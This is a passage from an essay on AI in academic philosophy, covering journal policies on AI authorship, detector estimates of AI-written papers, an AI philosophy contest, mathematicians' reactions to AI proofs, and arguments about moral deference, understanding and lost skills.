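A ban is also hardest on honest authors. Under the new rule, an editor would reject Goldstein, who said openly what he had done, but might well accept an author who did the same thing and kept quiet. Weinberg (2026), in *Mini-Heap*, links to an essay by Amos Wollen, who says that some authors in philosophy journals already use AI to write their articles without disclosing it. Wollen says they should disclose it, but the new rule gives them less reason to.

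The journal *Ethics* has a slightly different policy. It bars submissions that an AI has authored or co-authored, because AI tools can't take responsibility, according to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (December 2025). Authors may use AI-generated material if they say which tools they used and how. But under the policy, an author who asks a model for objections and presents them as their own commits plagiarism. That is a strict standard, since plenty of philosophers get objections from colleagues and forget who raised them.

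Philosophers may soon try to agree on common rules. The Marc Sanders Foundation is paying for a conference in New York in April 2027, and the confirmed participants include the editors of *Mind*, *Noûs*, *Ethics*, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* and several other journals. Two commenters on Weinberg's announcement doubted that philosophers could coordinate. One of them, Kenny Easwaran, thought the profession was too large and diverse. He also doubted that it should coordinate, and preferred to let smaller groups try different responses.

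### A human sponsor

Before Goldstein's article appeared, some philosophers had argued that journals should publish an excellent paper by an AI if a human philosopher sponsors it. Their premise is that journals exist to make important contributions available. If an AI has found the best objection to a theory, the people who work on that theory are worse off for not knowing about it, whoever gets the credit.

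A sponsor would answer the complaint that nobody can hold a model accountable, because a named person would have read the paper and risked their reputation on it. Sponsorship could also help limit the number of submissions. If each philosopher could sponsor only one paper a year, it wouldn't matter that a model can write a thousand in a day, because sponsors would have to choose among them and would have good reason to choose carefully.

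Goldstein did more than a sponsor would have to, since the thesis and some of the arguments were his. But in a case like his, "sponsor" would be a more honest label than "sole author". Using it would also partly address Lazar's concern about credentials. A hiring committee could count sponsored papers separately, as evidence of taste, which it might value even in a candidate who has never written a philosophy paper.

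The proposal relies heavily on sponsors, however. Schwitzgebel's doubts about authors who merely approve a model's text apply even more to sponsors, who do nothing else. Young philosophers looking for jobs might sponsor whatever seemed likely to impress referees. Kaufman thinks a philosopher's work expresses that person's history and outlook, so on his view a sponsored paper would express nobody's. He can't accept the proposal without giving up that view, but someone who wants true answers has little reason to reject it.

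A sponsor also gains less than a supervisor does. A supervisor who writes an article with a student also helps the student become a better philosopher. Kaufman complains that one enthusiast saw no difference between using AI and employing graduate assistants. In reply to Kaufman's essay, Michel Xhignesse pointed out that philosophers give assistants work partly to train them.

### How much AI is already in the journals

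Around the time of the ban, Daily Nous said that journals were receiving AI-written work but that it wasn't clear how much. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today’s Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance.

Noichl ran 11,957 published papers through MELD, a free AI-text detector trained on texts of known origin. MELD represents each word or piece of a word, in context, as a list of numbers and compares this list with stored examples typical of people and of various AI models. This produces a score, and the user decides how high it must be for a paper to count as AI text. Noichl set the cut-off so that MELD wrongly flagged 1% of papers from 2021 and 2022. Practically all of these papers were written by people, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022.

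We can correct the estimate for mistakes of this sort. Let *s* be the true share of papers with AI text, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human papers that it wrongly flags. The share it flags altogether is *sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*, so

*s* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

MELD's makers report that in their own test it detects 99.7% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. If MELD flagged 12% of the 2026 papers and were as accurate on philosophy as in that test, the true share of AI-written papers would be (0.12 − 0.01)/(0.997 − 0.01), or about 11%.

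MELD may not do as well on philosophy, though. Noichl suspects that it is worse than Pangram, the best-known commercial detector, at recognising text from the newest models. If MELD caught only 70% of the papers with AI text, the true share would be about 16%. But philosophers who read a lot of AI prose may also start to write like it. If that had raised the rate of false alarms from 1% to 4%, the true share would be about 8%. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that AI assistance is common enough to matter but still far from the norm.

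Money was one reason for using MELD. Pangram would have cost about $5 a paper, or some $60,000 for the whole sample. Its makers claim that it wrongly flags only one human text in 10,000. Noichl accepts that his own standard is much less strict, because he wanted a general picture and wasn't judging individual authors. He was right not to judge them, since on the figures above about one in thirteen of the papers MELD flagged would be false positives.

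Noichl's 12% includes any text that appeared to have been generated by a model or passed through one, even if the model had only polished or translated it. The figure therefore doesn't show that machines wrote 12% of recent philosophy, though that will probably be the most common misreading. A philosopher who thinks through an argument in Polish and asks Claude to put it into English counts the same as someone who supplied only a topic. MELD can try to tell such cases apart, but Noichl didn't use it for that, and he says that separating editing and translation from full generation is still difficult.

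Journals can also take a year or more to publish an article, so papers published in 2026 partly reflect how philosophers used AI in 2024 and 2025, and current use is probably higher. Noichl also found that AI-generated text was increasingly clogging the servers where philosophers post papers before publication.

The estimate measures how often philosophers use AI and provides very little evidence of how well AI does philosophy. Referees accepted all of these papers, so a paper with AI text can evidently be good enough to publish, but nobody knows whether the AI text improved them. It would be interesting to compare flagged and unflagged papers from the same journals after a few years to see which ones other philosophers had found worth answering.

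### A competition for machine philosophy

Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, of the National University of Singapore, have designed a contest that tests new work more directly. According to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, they want to gauge AI's philosophical abilities in a way other philosophers can inspect. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. The essays had to be "primarily AI-generated", with some human guidance allowed, and each entrant had to submit a report on how they produced them.

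*AI Philosophy Competition*, the organisers' announcement, lists David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Cian Dorr and Kenny Easwaran among the judges, and the organisers expected to add more. Forethought Research is funding the prizes. The best essay wins $3,000, and the next two win $2,000 and $1,000. Another $5,000, nearly half of the total, is for creative methods of getting good philosophy out of a model. The organisers will announce the results at the end of January 2027.

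The reports on method should help with the problem that made Goldstein's article so hard to interpret, because they will give the judges some idea of what the people contributed. But choosing which essays to submit is a contribution too. Suppose a model writes an excellent essay only once in a hundred attempts. Somebody who generates 500 essays has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of getting at least one excellent essay. If they can recognise it, they may win with a model that usually writes bad essays. The winning essay will show the best that a person and a model managed together, but a laboratory that wants reliable answers from the model alone would also need to know how good the other 499 essays were.

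The contest also has no category for essays by people. If the judges say that the best entry is good, readers won't know whether it is as good as a strong graduate student's essay or as good as Parfit's work. The organisers could find out fairly easily next time by including a few human essays and telling the judges only afterwards. This would also keep the judges from being harsher on machines than on people, or more impressed by them, which is a real risk when they know that a machine wrote what they are reading.

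### Moving the goalposts or learning

There is some evidence that philosophers treat philosophy written by AI differently when they know AI wrote it. Yibo Meng, Bingyi Liu, Lyumanshan Ye and Yan Guan followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. The participants assessed philosophical responses without knowing who or what had written them, rated their own familiarity with AI, and gave interviews about its role in philosophical discussion.

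According to the researchers' summary, quoted in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026), the philosophers interviewed resisted AI at first, then accepted it as a tool, and finally arrived at a principled criticism of it. They increasingly recognised its formal competence, but they "sharpened the boundaries" around what they counted as genuine philosophical thinking, which they now tied to understanding, having a body and taking responsibility. In the blind assessments, they credited the AI's answers with kinds of originality that people normally associate with human philosophers.

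An unkind explanation is that whenever a model did something the philosophers had thought required a philosopher, they decided it wasn't really philosophy. The researchers suggest that taking part in the study may instead have made the philosophers think harder about what is distinctively human in their work. Weinberg suspects both explanations are partly right. With only 16 participants, the study is too small to support conclusions about the profession.

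Philosophers often revise definitions in response to counterexamples. When Gettier's case of the ten coins suggested that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, many added further conditions to the definition of knowledge, and this was generally not seen as an unfair way to exclude the case. Suppose a philosopher in 2023 defined philosophy as producing original arguments, and then saw a model produce some, apparently without understanding anything. The philosopher could consistently conclude either that the model does philosophy or that the definition left something out.

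Something similar happened with chess. People once thought that a machine would need real intelligence to beat the world champion. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, many decided that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought. This was partly a discovery, though it also looks like an excuse, because Deep Blue won largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing but play chess.

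One way to tell whether participants have learned something or are making excuses is to apply the new standard to people. If genuine philosophy requires a willingness to question one's own conceptual framework, many competent journal articles written by people aren't genuine philosophy either. A participant who accepts this has learned something, or at least has a consistent view, while one who exempts the human articles is just protecting the profession. It would also help to ask participants now what a model would have to do to change their minds, write down their answers, and show them those answers in three years.

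Some of the new requirements are better than others. Taking responsibility matters for deciding who should be an author, but it has little to do with whether an argument works. If an anonymous pamphlet contained a decisive objection to utilitarianism, nobody would think the objection weaker because no one had taken responsibility for it. Having a body may matter for some premises about pain or beauty, though it is hard to see what it adds to a proof in population ethics. Understanding is the most promising of the three, because a thinker who understands an argument should be able to adapt it when the case changes, and researchers can test whether a model does that.

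The interviews and the blind assessments don't strictly contradict each other. A philosopher can find an answer original and still deny that whatever produced it was thinking. If waves happened to leave a valid proof in the sand, that wouldn't show that the sea could do mathematics. So the participants were entitled to say that AI isn't a philosopher, whatever scores they gave it. But the researchers have a point when they complain about the participants' expectations. A philosopher who repeatedly rates AI answers as original in blind assessments should stop predicting that AI will have nothing original to offer.

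## What is lost if a machine does the thinking

Suppose AI systems overcome all these weaknesses and produce philosophy as good as the best human work. Anyone could ask one whether eating meat is wrong and get a better answer in a minute than they would reach in a year of thinking. It isn't obvious that they would be missing anything, since few people feel deprived when a calculator does their long division.

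### Eleanor gives up meat

In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), Alison Hills describes a woman called Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. She knows the friend is reliable, so she believes the answer. Suppose Eleanor gives up meat as a result, and her adviser is a machine with an excellent record.

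If the machine is right and Eleanor has good reason to trust it, she probably *knows* that eating meat is wrong, much as people know their own date of birth because someone told them. But she doesn't *understand* why it is wrong. If a host asks why she won't eat lamb, she can only say that the machine is usually right, and if he offers her oysters instead, she has to ask the machine whether eating those is wrong too.

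Two of Eleanor's friends have also given up meat, Frank because farm animals suffer and Grace because farming them heats the planet. A cousin who won't give up meat asks whether it would at least be better to switch from beef to chicken. Grace says yes, since cattle produce far more greenhouse gas per kilo of meat. Frank says no, since it takes more than a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one cow, and most of them live badly. All three friends gave the same answer about eating meat, but Eleanor has no idea whether to side with Frank or Grace about chicken.

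Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, work out the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases, such as the oysters. A natural addition is the ability to defend the conclusion, which means telling a serious objection from a silly one. Eleanor can know that eating meat is wrong without having any of these abilities.

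### The argument against delegating

If understanding is what people want from philosophy, there is a simple argument against leaving it to machines:

1. The value of philosophy lies in the understanding that people get from it.
2. People can't get understanding just by being told things.
3. People who delegate philosophy to a machine are just told its results.
4. So delegated philosophy loses its value.

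Hills defends something close to the second premise for ethics. Suppose the machine adds that eating meat is wrong because farm animals suffer. Eleanor can now repeat a reason, but she may not notice that the same reason applies to eggs from caged hens. Hills would say she knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why.

Paulina Sliwa rejects this distinction. In "Understanding and Knowing" (2015), she argues that understanding why something is so is the same as knowing why it is so. On her view, each reason the machine supplies gives Eleanor a little more understanding, and people who understand a subject well simply know a lot about it. Both views may be partly right. Students who have heard ten well-chosen examples can usually deal with an eleventh, but some can recite all ten and still get the eleventh wrong.

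Hills and Sliwa also disagree about whether it matters. Eleanor refuses the lamb because her adviser disapproves of eating it, not because she is concerned about lambs. Hills thinks an act has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. But people who know that anger has clouded their judgement often ask a friend whether they are being unfair to a colleague, and we usually think better of them for asking. Sliwa argues in "In Defense of Moral Testimony" (2012) that people who take such advice because they want to do the right thing can deserve full credit. She thinks cases like Eleanor's seem odd for other reasons, for instance because it is hard to know whom to trust on a controversial question. This is a good defence of what Eleanor does at dinner, but a weaker one of someone who goes twenty years without wondering what is wrong with eating lamb.

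The first premise is too strong. People who think philosophy is for finding true answers would say that Eleanor already has most of what she needed. But even they might accept a weaker premise. One commenter on Kaufman's essay pointed out that even if philosophy aims at important truths, it could still be valuable for philosophers themselves to grasp something by working it out, alone or with others. The commenter thought this value might outweigh the time saved by using AI. Deciding whether to delegate then means weighing one good against another. In Eleanor's case the lamb's interests also count, and the lamb is equally well off whether or not she understands why she refused it.

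### Books, tutors and ventilators

The third premise looks the weakest, because people have always learned philosophy from others. Hardly anyone who became a vegetarian after reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) had thought of the argument first. Singer supplied it, and readers looked for flaws in it. Eleanor could use the machine in the same way. She could ask for its reasons, argue with them, and have it test her view on cases like oysters and eggs, which a book can't do.

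Stuart makes a similar point about science in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*. The paper discusses a kind of understanding that consists of skills tied to particular tasks, which people can learn and partly control. Stuart argues that no current or near-future algorithm has this kind of understanding, but that scientists can improve their own skills by using AI as a tool or collaborator.

People may not use AI like that. In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand students practising mathematics at a Turkish high school. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a tutor version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer, and a third had neither. Practice scores rose by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and by 127% with the tutor. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary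 chatbot did 17% worse than the third group. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as the third group, so the hints prevented most of the harm but left no lasting benefit.

The students with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the answer. Eleanor did the same, and so would many people who want to know whether they may eat lamb. The experiment used an old model and tested school mathematics, but it is fairly good evidence that people can get better results while learning less, and that the system's design makes a large difference.

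Some people have no time to learn. Clay describes the ambition of Pensatura as "philosophy on demand", judgement fast enough to inform consequential decisions. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator, two patients who need it, and an hour to decide. The patients need her to choose rightly far more than they need her to understand the ethics of the choice. David Enoch argued in 2014 that people who refuse to defer to a more reliable moral adviser take an extra risk of wronging others. If, to use invented numbers, the doctor would choose rightly 70% of the time and the machine 90%, she would make about twenty more wrong choices in a hundred such decisions by thinking for herself.

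This argument is strong if we know that the machine is right 90% of the time. But nobody has an answer key for such decisions, and an excellent record in physics doesn't show that the machine makes them well. The doctor will also have to face the family of the patient who didn't get the ventilator. She can read them the machine's explanation, but they will probably ask questions it doesn't cover. A doctor who defers today can study the reasons next week, so an emergency is a poor reason to keep deferring after it ends.

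### The mathematicians' complaint

Mathematicians are already facing a version of this problem. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that 25 Fields medalists issued a declaration a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. Terence Tao, one of the 25, published the text on 11 September as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but they describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

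A solution to a famous problem was a good proxy for progress in mathematical understanding, which is hard to measure directly, because nobody could find one without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a textbook could explain them to students. According to Tao and the other signatories, companies that race to solve problems as a benchmark often announce solutions without leaving time for this work. A solution can then improve a company's results on the benchmark without showing that mathematicians understand more.

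The mathematician Timothy Gowers agrees with much of the declaration. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote down the cubes and looked at the gaps between them:

- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- gaps: 7, 19, 37, 61
- gaps between the gaps: 12, 18, 24
- and once more: 6, 6

He noticed that the process always ends in a row of the same number, whatever the power. For *n*th powers, that number is *n*! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but it helped him understand the subject much better when a teacher later covered it. If a machine had given him a proof at the start, he might well have missed this.

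Gowers didn't sign the declaration, because he thinks it describes only some mathematicians. Some want to solve problems and value understanding as a means of doing so, while others have these priorities reversed. He thinks it has been good to have both kinds, and counts himself among the people the declaration might seem to criticise. Philosophers are similarly divided over whether understanding or truth matters more.

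Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains a sharper reply from Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody is sorry that satellites now do it.

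The longitude example is less helpful than it looks. Sailors wanted to know their longitude to avoid rocks, and a satellite can give it to them. The signatories are talking about people who wanted to understand mathematics, and a correct answer from a machine doesn't give them that understanding.

The parallel with philosophy is only partial. A theorem is still useful when hardly anyone understands its proof, because a proof checker can confirm it and other people can build on it. Philosophers have no such checker for most of their conclusions, so they test a conclusion by understanding the reasons for it and looking for a premise to reject. If nobody understood the machine's argument that eating meat is wrong, nobody would be in a good position to judge the conclusion. This is an extra reason why understanding matters in philosophy, and it applies even to people who care only about true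 answers.

In another way, philosophers have less to complain about. They never had many solved problems to use as a proxy for insight, but they did have published papers, which hiring committees treat as evidence that the author can think. M. Levent Doğan, the other contributor to Proofs and Prompts, observes that mathematical institutions spent decades rewarding output, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing it. The same criticism applies to philosophy departments that count articles.

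Gowers suspects that most signatories are worried less about what each mathematician understands than about what mathematicians understand collectively. Collective understanding also matters to an equilibrist, who wants philosophers to understand the available positions. No philosopher understands them all, but somebody now understands each well-developed position and can explain it to the others. A machine could add positions faster than people could learn to defend them, and then nobody would understand the new ones.

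### Being beaten to a discovery

People may also mind not having made the discovery themselves. *The breaking of the world* (Yancey, 2026) quotes a commenter who had worked for 24 years on one of the mathematical problems solved in a batch of proofs that OpenAI published. The commenter had enjoyed the thousands of hours of work, and compared hearing that the problem was solved to hearing that an ex-girlfriend had died suddenly.

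In October 2026 Daniel Greco offered a more cheerful view. In Weinberg's summary, if we lose something significant when AI makes a discovery before we do, that seems to imply that we also gain something significant. This is convincing when a discovery matters because of what people can do with it. A researcher who narrowly misses being the first to find a cure for malaria has lost a great deal, but only because the cure is so valuable, and everyone now has it.

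Greco's argument is less convincing when the value comes from the attempt. Suppose a climber has trained for years to be the first person to reach a summit, and a company lands a robot there first. The climber can still be the first person, but some of the glory has gone, and nobody has gained much, because nobody needed a robot on the summit. A defender could reply that being first to the top was never a significant *discovery*. That seems right, but then the argument covers only the part of philosophy that is like finding a cure. If philosophy is for changing the thinker, a machine's discovery may bring very little gain.

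Such losses also fall mostly on a few people. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities?* discusses Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He later told the *New York Times* that he had retired because he could no longer enjoy the game. Lee presumably understood Go as well as before, but he no longer saw the point of playing. Ordinary players had always known that somebody could beat them easily, and many kept playing. Most philosophers already know they will never be as good as Kant, so a machine that good might not discourage them much.

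### Love letters and lived lives

Sometimes people want a particular person to do the thinking. The essay about Lee also mentions a case from the ethicist Paula Boddington, in which a machine can write a better love letter than you can to the person you love. Most people would still prefer the clumsier letter from you. They want to know that you tried to find the words, and a machine's letter can't give them that, however well written it is.

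According to Weinberg, Jordan MacKenzie defends such reactions, arguing that AI threatens our "valuing practices" and that negative judgements about AI taking over creative and caring activities are justified. Some philosophical thinking seems to be a way of caring. A man who lies awake wondering whether he has been fair to his sister is already treating her as someone who matters, and he would be doing less of that if he sent the facts to a machine and went to sleep. But it is hard to say the same of someone checking whether five axioms about population size are consistent. MacKenzie's argument is therefore most relevant to questions about how to treat the people we know, and less relevant to much of what philosophy journals publish.

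*What AI philosophers lack* (Chiodo, 2026) begins with a 2023 test of AI on complex philosophical questions and concludes that AI philosophy can't replace human philosophy, because human philosophy has authors with "aesthetic existences" and therefore a capacity for "meta-sensemaking". The paper connects this difference with the one between autonomy and automation, which it treats as a kind of randomness.

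These are difficult terms, but if an aesthetic existence is roughly a life that someone senses and shapes, the claim is plausible for some books. Marcus Aurelius wrote about death as a man who expected to die, and readers take comfort partly from knowing that he tried to live by what he wrote. If a machine had written the same sentences, readers would know only that the advice sounded good. But hardly anyone who reads Gettier's paper knows anything about his life, and its counterexample of the man with ten coins in his pocket would be just as good if a machine had invented it.

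Chiodo's argument therefore works best if philosophy is for expressing an outlook, as Kaufman thinks, or for learning how to live. Readers can also make sense of their own lives with the help of a text that isn't based on anyone's experience. A reader who recognises her grief in something a machine wrote has learned something about that grief, though she may feel cheated when she finds out where the text came from.

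### Skill and self-government

Eleanor doesn't understand one conclusion. If she also stopped thinking about moral questions, she might lose the *skill* of working them out. And if she arranged her life around conclusions she couldn't assess, she might lose some *self-government*, meaning control over how she lives. One of these losses can happen without the others. A retired judge may still understand decisions that she no longer has the skill to reach. A farmer with excellent judgement loses some self-government if ministers close his farm on a machine's advice and can't tell him why.

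There is good evidence from outside philosophy that people can lose skills by relying on AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Spotting polyps is also quite different from spotting a hidden premise, and nobody seems to have measured whether relying on AI makes philosophers worse at spotting hidden premises.

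Philosophers who stopped looking for flaws in arguments would probably become worse at grading AI systems, which takes the same skill, and they might not notice. Students who let machines find the flaws might never acquire the skill. Tao and the other medallists say that mathematicians often give students problems mainly to develop their skills, and a student who hands such a problem to a machine gets only the solution. Philosophy teachers set essays for the same reason.

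Self-government is harder to measure. In a 1784 essay, Kant complained about people who find it convenient not to think, and so rely on a book for their understanding, a pastor for their conscience and a doctor for their diet. Eleanor's machine can do all three jobs. The first commenter on Kaufman's essay, who isn't an academic, values philosophy for helping us question what we were brought up to believe, and doesn't see how AI could contribute to that. That seems too pessimistic, since a machine could point out assumptions that nobody around us questions. But someone who then accepted what the machine told them in place of what their parents taught them wouldn't be any freer.

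One experiment suggests that people may not notice when a chatbot influences their moral judgements. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT, which had argued on different occasions both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. The participants' judgements tended to follow whichever advice they had read, even when they knew that it came from a chatbot. Yet about 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without it. The result shows that people can be poor judges of whether an opinion is their own, but not that chatbots change how people live, since the participants only read a short text about an imaginary case.

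You can take advice without losing self-government. If you want to be healthy and a doctor tells you to eat less salt, you chose the goal and the doctor supplied only the means. A philosophical adviser may tell you which goals to have, which leaves less for you to decide. You can still ask for reasons and ignore the advice if they seem bad, so you lose little as long as you can assess those reasons. Eleanor can also stop consulting the machine whenever she likes, and her choice of dinner mostly affects her.

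A government that banned meat on the machine's advice would be different, because farmers and shoppers would have to obey whether or not they trusted the machine. The philosopher David Estlund has argued that knowing best doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. Even if the machine was right, citizens could reasonably want reasons they could examine, and officials who didn't understand the advice couldn't defend it against objections. The same problem would arise for the laboratory in Clay's example, which must decide how much authority to give an AI system that helped design its own tests. If the staff took another AI system's advice without being able to assess it, that system would in effect be deciding how much authority the first one should have.
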